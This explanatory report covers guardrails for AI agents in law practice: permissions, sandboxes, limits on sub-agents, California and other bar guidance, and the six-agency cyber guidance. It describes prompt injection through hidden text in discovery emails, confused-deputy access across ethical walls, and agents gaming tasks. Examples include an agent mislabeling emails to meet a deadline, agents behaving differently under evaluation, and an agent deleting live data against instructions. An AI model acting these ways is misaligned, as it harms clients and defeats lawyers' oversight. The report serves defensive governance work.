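# Guardrails for AI agents in law practice: permissions, sandboxes and limits on sub-agents

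## AI agents in a law office and the three limits

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out with tools, without a person prompting each one. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching a document store, sending an email or running code. Law firms use agents to review documents, extract data from contracts and build chronologies of a dispute. These agents work inside the firm's own computer systems, often with access to client files, so the firm has to set three limits. Permissions determine what an agent may reach and do, sandboxes determine where it runs, and limits on sub-agents determine whether it may hand work to other agents.

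### How an agent works

Suppose a former sales manager sues her employer over an unpaid bonus. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, her lawyers ask for every message about the bonus from the first half of 2025. The employer's law firm then has the routine job of finding those messages, holding back the ones the law protects, and handing over the rest.

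A paralegal using a chatbot to review emails runs the search herself, pastes the emails into the chat window, asks whether each one is relevant, and copies the answers into a spreadsheet. In *Agentic AI following GenAI’s growth trajectory in legal*, Warren describes this as working back and forth, and contrasts it with agents, which need human input only at points fixed in advance.

An agent gets the request once. Software then sends the model the firm's standing instructions, the task, and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text that the software can execute, such as a call to the search tool for the word "bonus" between two dates. The software runs the search, adds the result (say, 3,100 emails) to the earlier text, and calls the model again on the longer text. The model might then request the first fifty emails, find that executives called the bonus "the Q2 true-up",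 and call for a search on that phrase without being told to. The loop continues until the model returns a finished answer or reaches a cap on steps or cost. The agent's memory is this growing text plus any notes it saves to a file. The notes help because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and thousands of emails may not fit.

In this loop, the model only produces text. Other software opens the file or sends the email, and at that point a firm can install a check that applies regardless of what the model has written.

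People in the field disagree about how much autonomy the word "agent" implies. Butler (2026), in *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*, quotes Ankita Upadhyay of Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher and software company, who says that generative AI gives an answer while agentic AI "takes an action". O'Grady and O'Grady (2025), in *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, define agents more loosely, as discrete tools that use AI to complete tasks. They consider the line between a tool and an autonomous actor unimportant because the difference can be "little more than the ability to hit send". But that ability matters for security. If two systems run the same model on the same instructions and only one can send email, that one is far more dangerous to a client.

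### How far law firms use them

Lawyers already use agents widely, though few organisations have deployed them throughout. Carolino (2026), in *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI*, reports a survey from summer 2026 in which 62 percent of participants used agentic AI for work, including document review, fact chronologies, data extraction and weekly reports on legal holds (orders to preserve evidence). The sample was 104 people across law firms and corporate legal departments, and DISCO, which sells litigation technology, published the results, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. Warren summarises a Thomson Reuters survey that put organisation-wide adoption below 20 percent in the first half of 2026, with about half of respondents planning or considering some use. The two findings are compatible because a lawyer who uses an agent for a single chronology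 counts in DISCO's figure even if the rest of the organisation doesn't use agents.

Fasken, a large Canadian law firm, was rolling out a platform from the legal AI company Legora to nearly 1,000 lawyers in its corporate and litigation practices in September 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *How Fasken helped build Legora’s AI tool it now uses firmwide*). The priority uses include due diligence (checking a company's records before a deal) and transcripts of pre-trial questioning. Fasken had started its agent experiments in its venture capital group because the work there is structured and repetitive.

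Law firms are keen on generative AI but also worried about it. The International Legal Technology Association surveyed more than 500 member firms in 2026. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* that generative AI entered the firms' list of biggest security challenges for the first time, ranking second behind the behaviour of their own users.

### Permissions, sandboxes and limits on sub-agents

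A permission is a right to read, change, send or run something. The agent in the bonus case needs to read the email the client has collected and write in a review spreadsheet. It doesn't need to open other clients' files, delete anything or send mail outside the firm. The security rule of least privilege is to give an agent only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. This limits what the agent can touch if it makes a mistake or somebody manipulates it. The rule doesn't prevent errors within those permissions, so an agent allowed to mark emails "not relevant" can still mark the wrong ones.

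Some permissions should depend on a person's approval. An approval gate is a point where software blocks an action until a named person allows it, and outgoing messages are the obvious place for one. Andrea Alliston, who leads knowledge and practice innovation at Fasken, told Wilbur that nobody should want a communication to leave the firm before a person has looked at it and is comfortable with the advice. Busy lawyers may forget this check if it is only a habit, but an approval gate holds the message until someone approves it.

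A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. (A regulatory sandbox is unrelated. It is a scheme in which a regulator lets businesses try out new services under relaxed rules.) Firms need sandboxes as well as permissions because agents often write and run code. To remove duplicates from 3,100 emails, the agent in the bonus case would probably write a short program. On an ordinary office computer, that program could read any folder the user's account can read and contact addresses on the internet without calling any of the tools on the agent's list, so restrictions on the search tool or the email tool would not stop it. A sandbox limits where the code and the data can go, but data can still leave by email if the agent also has an email tool that runs outside the sandbox.

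A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates or calls to do part of a task. The agent in the bonus case might split the emails among ten sub-agents, have each read 310, and merge their reports. O'Grady and O'Grady report that technologists increasingly find that several agents working together handle multi-part tasks more accurately and flexibly. But when an agent delegates a task to another, it can pass on its permissions too. If every sub-agent inherits all the first agent's permissions, eleven agents have the access the firm approved for one. If the first agent can call another agent with wider access, such as one that handles billing for the whole firm, it may obtain through that agent what the firm refused to give it directly. Limits on sub-agents restrict how far work and authority spread. A firm can forbid delegation, cap the number of sub-agents, or require that none receives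 more permissions than the agent that created it.

Delegation also makes responsibility less clear, because each extra agent lengthens the chain of autonomous decisions behind a document. Butler reports that Upadhyay lists such chains among the risks, because nobody can easily tell where human judgment ended.

The North Carolina Bar Association's *The Emergence of Agentic AI*, which first ran in an American Bar Association magazine in summer 2025, suggests that lawyers ask vendors what client data the agent will access, whether the firm can control permissions, and whether a person can give final approval. Its questions don't cover the other two limits, which are where the agent's code runs and whether it may call other agents. *Exposing the Risk Surface of Agentic AI in the Practice of Law* (Murray, April 2026) recommends secure environments alongside least privilege, and includes failures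 that cascade from agent to agent among the risks.

### Why documents can be hostile

A model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the model will read, so that the model treats it as an instruction. One of the emails in the bonus case might contain a line, in white letters on a white background, with an instruction for any AI system to copy the whole folder to an outside address. A human reviewer wouldn't see the line, but software that extracts the text would pass it to the model. Developers train models to disregard such text, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. When an injection works, the attacker needs no password, because the firm's agent acts with the firm's permissions. Security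 engineers call a program with wide permissions a confused deputy when someone who lacks those permissions induces it to use them on their behalf.

Unlike many businesses, a litigation team can't keep its agents away from text by strangers, because its job includes reading what the other side has written. Its agents will work through the opponent's document productions, pleadings and exhibits, and perhaps through emails from would-be clients unknown to the firm. The opponent knows that the firm will process these documents and has a reason to interfere. A lawyer who planted hidden instructions would risk court sanctions and a career, so the likelier culprits are people with less to lose, such as a party or a witness. The client's own mailbox is also a risk, because it holds years of spam and phishing, and an injection aimed at nobody in particular can work just as well on a law firm's agent.

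### What the firm has to protect

Law firms organise their work by matter, meaning one client case or transaction, and they file documents and limit access to them the same way. When two matters conflict, a firm may put up an ethical wall, which keeps people on one matter from seeing the files of the other. Suppose a lawyer who used to represent the sales manager joins the firm defending the employer. With a wall in place, she cannot open the bonus file, and her colleagues may not discuss it with her. If the wall fails, a court may disqualify the entire firm from the case.

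An agent that can search every matter in the firm breaches that wall. The new lawyer might ask it an innocent question about bonus disputes and get back a paragraph from the file she must never see. Saved notes create the same problem more slowly, when an agent records something on one matter and retrieves it on another. Murray includes this kind of memory leakage among the new risks. Butler reports Upadhyay's warning that one mistake in setting permissions can expose client data across matters, silently and repeatedly, until somebody notices.

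Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. An opponent generally cannot force the client to reveal them, but the client can lose the protection by letting outsiders see them. In the bonus case, the most damaging email may well be one in which the company's own lawyer advised that it owed the money. If the agent includes that email in the production, the other side may have read it before anyone notices the mistake. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) may still preserve the privilege in federal court if the disclosure was inadvertent and the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct the error. The limits on the agent would be part of the evidence on whether those preventive steps were reasonable.

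Lawyers' duty of confidentiality is broader than privilege and covers all information relating to the representation, whatever its source. It appears in the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in the form that each state adopts. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and its comment 8 says this includes keeping up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". A lawyer doesn't need to know how to build an agent, but one who doesn't know which files it can open will struggle to meet that standard. Lawyers may not be able to avoid agents forever, either. The ABA's ethics committee, in a 2024 opinion that O'Grady and O'Grady quote, thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually need generative AI to do certain tasks competently.

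Rule 1.6(c) requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of client information, and unauthorised access to it. A leak therefore does not by itself prove a violation. The comments to the rule list factors for judging whether efforts were reasonable, including the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, and the cost and difficulty of adding them. A firm that gave an agent access to every matter, when it could have narrowed that access in an afternoon, would have a weak defence on cost and difficulty.

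Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers, and its drafters had paralegals, investigators and outside vendors in mind. It uses the word "person", which fits software awkwardly, but its substance applies well enough. Lawyers who manage a firm must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that a helper's conduct is compatible with the lawyers' obligations. A supervising lawyer is responsible for a helper's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

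Agents strain this rule most through their speed. A junior's draft waits until someone reads it, but an agent can send a message to a client or file a document before anyone has reviewed the reasoning behind it, as Upadhyay points out in Butler's report. By the time a supervisor finds out, it may be too late to prevent any harm. Murray holds that the human lawyer still remains ultimately responsible. If so, lawyers have to do much of the supervision before the agent starts, by setting its permissions, the environment it runs in and what it may delegate. Each state decides how much of this its regulator will spell out, and California took up the question in 2026.

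## California's 2026 guidance: what a bar regulator requires

The State Bar of California regulates the state's lawyers. On 14 May 2026 its trustees approved a revised guide to AI, according to its *Ethics & Technology Resources*. The State Bar's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a November 2023 version that had no section on agents. The California Supreme Court (2025) had prompted the change with a letter that singled out tools able to plan and carry out tasks with little or no human intervention. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) told the trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that a State Bar committee drafted the guide after its working group watched live demonstrations of agents.

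### Legal force

The guidance doesn't bind anyone by itself. Mohebbi and Brewer listed no amendments to the conduct rules and described the guidance as a resource for lawyers while further rules are under consideration. If a firm's agent leaked a client file, the State Bar would have to charge the lawyer under an existing duty, and the guidance would show how the Bar interprets that duty.

Some of those duties are stricter than others. California's Rule 1.1, on competence, covers only failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated, so a lawyer who carelessly chooses one wrong setting might not breach it. The state's confidentiality statute requires lawyers to preserve client secrets "at every peril" to themselves, though the committee's guidance describes that duty more mildly, as requiring reasonable efforts.

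The court's letter directed the State Bar to consider putting AI principles, including any on agents, into the official comments that accompany the conduct rules. The committee drafted comments to six rules, and a second round of public consultation closed on 6 August 2026 (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The court would still have to adopt the comments. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, points out that the term "agentic AI" appears nowhere in the draft. The State Bar's text on agents is therefore in the guidance, which carries less weight than the official comments would.

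Legislators meanwhile passed Senate Bill 574, which does bind lawyers from 1 January 2027. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* that the law lets lawyers use generative AI for assistance but not delegate the practice of law to it. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) questions what "delegate" and "the practice of law" mean, and notes that the ban, unlike the rest of the bill, does not allow for supervised delegation. The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, reads the law as allowing AI to help with research, drafting, discovery review and correspondence as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment. On that reading, the agent in the bonus case may sort emails, but a lawyer who lets it decide on its own which ones are privileged is taking a risk.

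The law also bars lawyers from entering confidential information into generative AI, according to Carolino's summary. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every agent that reads client files. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* describes the restriction as covering only public tools, which is more plausible.

### Access to client files

An agent, unlike a chatbot, may have a standing connection to the firm's email, messaging, calendars and document store. The committee treats this as an acute risk to confidentiality and warns that a badly configured agent may disclose information from one matter in another or expose privileged material. Lawyers must "carefully evaluate and limit" the agent's access.

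The matching technical setting is a read limit. In the bonus case, the firm could give the agent its own account with access only to the folder of collected emails. A search would then return nothing from other matters, whatever query the model ran. The firm would also have to keep the agent's saved notes inside that matter.

The guidance leaves open how narrow the limit must be. A firm that shuts the agent out of payroll but lets it search every client file has technically limited its access. The warning about disclosure across matters suggests that this isn't enough, but the committee did not require a separate limit for each matter. One reason not to require it is that some legitimate work needs wider access, such as checking a new client for conflicts or finding a clause that the firm negotiated years ago. The guidance also has no entry for the conflict-of-interest rules, which are why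 firms build ethical walls, so a firm has to infer from the confidentiality section that its agents must respect those walls.

Lawyers must also put "appropriate monitoring" in place. For an agent, that means a log of every file it opens and every tool it calls. The committee didn't specify how long to keep the log or who should read it, and a firm that reads it only after a leak can reconstruct the leak but not prevent it.

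### Sending and filing

Lawyers must not let an agent transmit client information outside the firm on its own without "appropriate safeguards and human review". This covers automated messages, filings and data transfers. The simplest way to comply is to give the agent no tool that sends anything. If it has to send email, the firm can require a person to approve each message first, though this protects little if people approve messages without reading them.

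The requirements for court filings are stricter. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and an agent may not file, communicate with the court or make representations by itself. The firm should therefore keep the password for the court's electronic filing system where the agent cannot access it. A paralegal could release an email to a records vendor, because the general provision requires only human review, but only a lawyer can release a filing. An approval gate that accepts a click from anyone in the office would not be enough for filings. Senate Bill 574 will also require lawyers to personally verify every citation in a court filing, whether it came from an agent, an associate or an old brief.

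"Data transfers" is harder to interpret. Most firms don't run the AI model on their own machines, so each turn of the agent's loop automatically sends client information to a vendor's servers. This may happen thousands of times a day, too often for anyone to approve each transfer. The committee presumably didn't mean to ban this, because it deals with vendors separately. Lawyers must look into how a product stores, uses and discloses data, without relying on marketing assurances, and may need to consult security experts. Reviewing the vendor once, before the agent starts work, is probably enough human review for these transfers, but the committee didn't say so.

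Web searches are less clear-cut. An agent that searches for the client's name together with "unpaid bonus" discloses something about the dispute to the search company. A firm could block web access, restrict it to a few legal databases, or accept the risk, and the guidance doesn't specify which.

### Supervision that grows with autonomy

The committee's main principle is that the more autonomy a system has, the more oversight its lawyer must build in. Under the confidentiality section, supervision must match the system's access as well as its autonomy. That wording is better for security because an agent that works alone for six hours on read-only copies can do less damage than one that takes only two steps, if one of them is emailing the other side.

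The guidance provides no scale for applying this principle. A firm might check a sample of the results from an agent that only sorts documents, and require approval for every message from one that writes to clients. But the guidance gives no sample size, and read literally it doesn't allow sampling at all, because lawyers remain responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". An agent that sorts 3,100 emails makes at least 3,100 decisions, and a lawyer who reviewed each of them would save little or no work by using the agent. Courts have accepted sampling for years as a check on older software that sorts documents in discovery, so a practical reading would allow it here too.

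The committee avoids the poor fit between Rule 5.3 and software by stating in a footnote that the duty of competence itself requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents". Stephens asks who counts as the supervising lawyer when an agent runs overnight. If supervision is part of competence, the natural answer is whichever lawyer uses the agent, including a sole practitioner with nobody to manage.

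That lawyer has to know how much the agent can do alone, when it may act without a prompt, which data it can reach and what safeguards exist. A firm could record all this on one page per agent. Lawyers must also reassess a system periodically, because vendors update their models, and again before using it for a new kind of legal task. The committee did not say how often the periodic reviews should happen. A firm could meet this requirement by fixing the model version and repeating its tests before accepting an update.

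### Sandboxes and sub-agents

The guidance doesn't require a sandbox. A firm could still decide it needs one to enforce the limit on data transfers, because code that the agent writes can bypass an approval gate on email. A sandbox with an outbound allowlist prevents this by blocking connections to any network address not on the list.

The guidance also sets no limits on how many sub-agents an agent may create or which permissions they may inherit. The general duty to limit access presumably covers sub-agents, since client information is no safer after passing through a second agent. The only remark on several agents working together is in the section on discrimination, where the committee warns that "multiple agents can compound any underlying bias" and lists hiring and client screening as areas where biased AI output could do harm.

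### The ABA's 2024 opinion and newer guidance

The American Bar Association set out the main national position on generative AI in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512, which deals with tools that respond to prompts. Its best-known requirement is that a lawyer get the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The ABA committee also foresaw that a tool might absorb one client's information and later reproduce it for a colleague working for another client.

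An agent can cause the same leak without any learning, by opening the wrong file. A contract that forbids the vendor to train on the firm's data therefore addresses the risk in Opinion 512 but does not restrict an agent that has access to every matter. A firm that last updated its AI policy in 2024 could comply with that opinion and still fall short of California's guidance.

The New York State Bar Association has since issued *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October. They include a guideline headed "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", separate from the one on supervising nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, and another on conflicts of interest, which California's guidance omits. Katz (2026) reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that the association's stated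 aims include keeping legal decisions in human hands. The association is voluntary and doesn't discipline lawyers, so its guidelines are advisory.

The Florida Bar is considering a proposed opinion that comes closer to addressing the problem of sub-agents. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, quotes its example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. With broad access, the agent could assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. This is a realistic example of how a harmless request can spread authority to other agents. Each task carries its own risks, and the drafters warn that a lawyer who fails to understand them can quickly violate the law or ethics rules. The proposal would also prohibit agents from taking depositions or negotiating claims, whereas California mostly allows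 agents to act under supervision. As of early December 2026, the Florida Bar had not voted on the proposal, but a committee vote was due within days and a final vote was likely in the spring.

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI system helps businesses recover small debts through the courts. The system takes a step only when the client approves it, and it cannot propose case law. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work. This arrangement is more specific than anything in California's guidance, but it is easier to be specific about one firm and one product.

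### Broad duties or specific settings

California's committee had to write for everyone from sole practitioners with a free chatbot to large firms with custom systems. A sole practitioner may be unable to build a sandbox, so a rule requiring one would in effect forbid her to use agents. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. The State Bar had to replace its 2023 guidance after two and a half years. The New York City Bar's ethics committee similarly argued in 2024 that lawyers need "guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions" in developing areas (NY Daily Record, 2024).

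Stephens, a director at Steno, which sells services to litigators, makes the opposite complaint. He worries that vague duties will make agents uneconomic, because a lawyer who checks only the final document may miss errors in the steps that led to it, but checking every step means redoing the work. Stephens was quoting a draft comment that required lawyers to verify "any output", and the guidance still has that broader wording. The State Bar's summary of the later version of the comment is milder. Under it, lawyers must exercise professional judgment over all aspects of their use of AI, but are expressly required to verify only cited legal authorities.

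Stephens describes one possible outcome in which agents get an exception and thorough verification of the final output is enough. That might work for accuracy, but it would be a poor rule for confidentiality. An agent could send the whole client file to a stranger halfway through its task and still produce an error-free chronology, and nobody would discover the leak by reading the chronology.

Giving the duties more legal force wouldn't make them clearer. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* cites Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, who calls Senate Bill 574 largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. The law firm rightly replies that a statute is uniform and enforceable in ways that scattered court rules and ethics opinions are not, but a lawyer who reads the ban on delegating the practice of law still won't know which folders her agent may open. Law360's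 *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee wants a national framework in the ABA's Model Rules. That framework would have the same problem.

The guidance's ban on autonomous court filing shows that a rule doesn't have to be broad to outlast particular products. The ban names no product and suits a firm of any size, but it is clear about exactly what a lawyer must block. The committee could have written a similar rule on access, such as one barring an agent working on one matter from opening another matter's files unless a lawyer has authorised it. Firms could still choose their own software and run conflict checks. Until a regulator writes such a rule, lawyers have to look for settings in the work of security specialists, including the joint guidance on agents from six national cyber agencies.

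## The six-agency security guidance and its advice to avoid sensitive work

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint security advice on AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two American bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. The five countries share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the document as their first cybersecurity guidance on agents, with over 100 recommendations in 30 pages.

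The agencies were far more specific about settings than the State Bar of California, and more cautious. They advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Most client work is sensitive, so a law firm has to decide whether this advice rules out its agents. The agencies wrote mainly for critical infrastructure and defence, and included a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice. Mayer Brown notes that the guidance lacks the force of law but may still influence regulators and industry standards.

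### Five classes of risk

The agencies start with "privilege risks", meaning excessive computer permissions, not attorney-client privilege. One of their examples is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. In a law firm, that bot could show a trainee that two partners are meeting a listed company and its bankers every night this week, which may be enough to reveal a takeover.

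Design and configuration risks come from choices before the agent starts work, such as adding a component that nobody has vetted. In the agencies' example, an agent that sorts customer support tickets relies on an outside scheduling component. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent's access to reach customer accounts, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A law firm would face the same risk if it added an outside booking tool to its client intake agent and ran that agent alongside the one that pays out client money.

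Behaviour risks concern agents that do something their owners didn't intend. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates, because updates require a restart. A document-review agent with a Friday deadline could finish on time by marking the last 800 emails "not relevant". Solicitors Journal's *Governing agentic AI in legal practice* gives the example of an agent that drafts a faulty clause, updates the contract and emails it without waiting for a lawyer's review.

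Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. For example, a research agent might get the deadline for a lawsuit wrong, a second agent might copy the date into a chronology, and a third might enter it in the firm's calendar. The agencies also warn that models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish harmful tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

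Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did. Logs are long, repetitive and scattered across several agents, and the same prompt may produce different actions the next time. For lawyers, this can put privilege in doubt. DWF's *From prompts to agents* describes an agent that prepares a project briefing and draws on legal memoranda without being told to. Some claims to privilege depend on the dominant purpose for creating a document, and that purpose may be unclear if no person chose its contents.

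### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In the agencies' scenario for excessive permissions, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save its staff trouble, the organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that seemed to pose little risk. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and no alert goes off.

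The agent is a confused deputy. The attacker needs no password for the finance system, because that system checks only whether the procurement agent is allowed to approve payments, which it is. The check works as designed, but it doesn't identify who prompted the agent to make the request.

The log has the same gap. It accurately records that the procurement agent approved an invoice with valid credentials, so an auditor looking for unauthorised users will find none. Monitoring software that looks for unusual behaviour may also find nothing to flag, because the agent routinely approves payments.

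The same thing can happen in a law firm without any attacker. In the bonus case, the document system won't open the file for the lawyer behind the ethical wall. But she can ask a research agent with access to every matter how the firm usually argues that a bonus was discretionary. The agent searches under its own account and may summarise the draft defence for her. The log shows only that the agent opened the draft, one of thousands of documents it opens. If the sales manager's new lawyers later ask the court to disqualify the firm, the firm can't use that log to show who saw what.

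Bloomberg Law's *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (2026) mentions a closely similar case, in which an employee from outside human resources uses an AI that serves that department. The remedy in both cases is to pass the user's identity along with the agent's request. The document system then opens a file only if the lawyer and the agent are both allowed to see it, and the log records both.

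This double check wouldn't stop a prompt injection that stays within the user's own permissions. A partner on the bonus case might ask the agent to summarise an email that contains hidden text telling the agent to collect the rest of the case file. The request would pass both checks because the partner and the agent both have access to that file. Preventing a leak then depends on limiting where the agent can send data.

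### Authorisation, identity and approval

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors want a central system to check an agent's identity and permissions at every request. If the check happens only at start-up, the agent can keep using an approval that is out of date. Suppose a review agent starts at nine in the morning, and at noon the firm discovers a conflict and bars it from the matter. An agent checked only at start-up would keep reading until it finished, but a check at every request would stop it from opening the next file. Software makes these checks, so even thousands of them take no staff time. But they rely on the firm's records being up to date. If the conflicts team announces the change by email and nobody updates the system, every check will still pass.

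Checking each request is part of an approach called zero trust, in which a system doesn't trust a user or program merely because it is inside the network or passed an earlier check. *Applying the Zero Trust Model to Manage Agentic AI Risks* (Kelly, Le and Franchilli, 2026) recommends this approach for agents because it constrains what an agent can do "rather than betting on how it will behave".

Each agent should also have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't listed. If an agent logs in as the lawyer who uses it, the firm can't tell from the log which of them took an action, and can't shut off the agent's account without locking out the lawyer. If several agents share a key, a thief who steals it can pose as any of them. The agencies would also bar agents from changing their own permissions, and from delegating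 without approval unless the grant is recorded and has an expiry time.

Someone also has to be responsible for each agent. The law firm Hunton interprets the guidance to mean that organisations should decide before launch who owns the system, who approves its access and who can suspend it. In a law firm these may be different people, and the lawyer supervising the bonus case may not know how to stop an agent at night.

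The agencies recommend extending autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. In the bonus case, the firm could first run the agent on a closed matter where the right answers are already known. Next, the agent could label live emails while a lawyer checks every label, and later only a sample. However, months of good results on ordinary emails are weak evidence of how the agent will respond to a rare attack, and the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A firm should therefore plant hostile documents in its tests, as LLRX's *Prompt Injection* (2026), an article for lawyers considering agents, also suggests.

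The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge the risk of its next step. An attacker who can inject an instruction to send a file can also add that the transfer is routine and needs no approval. A rule that every outgoing email needs approval doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The agencies' examples of actions that should wait for approval include sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want agents to stop and ask when a situation is uncertain, which is a useful extra safeguard but shouldn't be the only trigger for human review.

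The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because agents that run on the same model and read the same hostile document may all make the same mistake.

### Does the advice rule out client work?

"Low-risk" and "non-sensitive" are separate conditions. Removing duplicates from a copy of 3,100 emails is low-risk, because the firm still has the originals and can start again. But the emails are sensitive, and the duty of confidentiality is so broad that almost nothing in a client file counts as non-sensitive.

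The agencies are not entirely consistent about how strictly to limit agents. Their introduction limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but their conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that others may follow. They also warn against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, which leaves room for narrow access, and they describe safeguards for high-impact actions, which would be pointless if agents never took any. The most plausible reading is that the restriction applies for now, and that organisations may relax it as security methods mature.

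Law firms' client summaries of the guidance present this advice differently. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) repeats the restriction in full. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises starting with low-risk tasks but omits the word "non-sensitive", as do the summaries by Mayer Brown and Hunton. None of the four discusses what the restriction would mean for a law firm's own agents.

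The LLRX article comes close to recommending the strictest response, which is to keep agents away from client files. It says today's agents, as commonly used, are often too risky for sensitive legal matters but may be useful for bounded, reversible tasks. In support, it calculates that if each injection attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The calculation is correct, but no firm knows how many attempts it will face, and attempts aren't really independent because an attacker can reuse wording that works.

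If a firm bans agents, some lawyers may use them through personal accounts, where the firm has no control over permissions. Michael Murray, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, lists such "shadow AI" among the dangers of agents in law practice.

A firm could instead confine agents to administrative work. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), which appears to come from the legal software vendor Filevine, proposes a traffic-light system. Agents may run freely on "green" tasks, such as scheduling and sorting new enquiries. A lawyer verifies their work on "yellow" tasks, such as research memos and chronologies. Autonomous agents may not handle "red" tasks, such as final settlement negotiations.

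These colours reflect how much legal judgment a task requires, not how sensitive its data is. In the article's main example of a green task, an agent reads an email from a potential client, creates a folder and flags the enquiry for a conflicts check. That email may describe the person's most private problem, and because it comes from a stranger, it could also contain a prompt injection. The agencies' own examples of excessive permissions, a calendar bot and an email assistant, also involve administrative work. A firm that followed the restriction literally could use agents for little more than booking rooms or tracking changes to published court rules, and Hunton says organisations should first ask whether simpler automation would do.

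The remaining option is to use agents on client files with stronger limits and accept some risk. Mayer Brown allows for this by suggesting that organisations weigh the recommendations against their business priorities and tolerance for risk. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* recommends, as a baseline, running agents in isolated environments, granting them the minimum access, keeping a strict list of approved tools and data, and treating all outside content as potentially hostile.

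Murray (2026) also favours governing agents over avoiding them. His essay appeared in the Kentucky Bar Association's magazine in April, before the agencies' guidance, so it isn't a reply to it. Murray argues that once an AI system can plan, use tools and act, the ethical risks go far beyond leaks and invented citations. Agents can also misuse tools or take unauthorised actions, which brings in duties on candour, fees, the scope of the representation and the unauthorised practice of law. For example, an agent that accepts a settlement offer by email may leak nothing and still exceed what the client authorised. A firm that looked only at how sensitive the data was would miss this risk. Murray proposes remedies for firms and courts, including zero trust and human review.

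According to LLRX's analysis, the danger is greatest when an agent can read untrusted content, access confidential information and act in the outside world. A litigation team can't avoid untrusted content, and an agent that reviews client documents must be able to read them, so the most important limit is probably to remove the agent's ability to act outside. In the bonus case, the agent could label emails inside a sandbox that connects only to the model's vendor, with no tool for sending anything. It could still label emails wrongly, and the firm would still have to trust the vendor. This seems the most sensible option for document review, but it departs from the guidance's literal advice, so a firm that chooses it should record its reasons. Crowell & Moring recommends a "defensible record" that an organisation considered and addressed the risks, and such a record would help show reasonable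 efforts if a leak occurred.

The guidance does not let a firm calculate how much risk remains. The agencies report no tests of their recommended controls, and their scenarios are hypothetical. They acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. They also do not rank their recommendations by effectiveness. Written "do-not-do" rules appear in the same list as constraints that an agent cannot override, though the two offer very different protection. Crowell & Moring cites a technology company whose founder disclosed that its agent had deleted live data despite explicit instructions not to run destructive commands.

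## Written instructions against enforced limits: the ten commandments proposal and the deleted inbox

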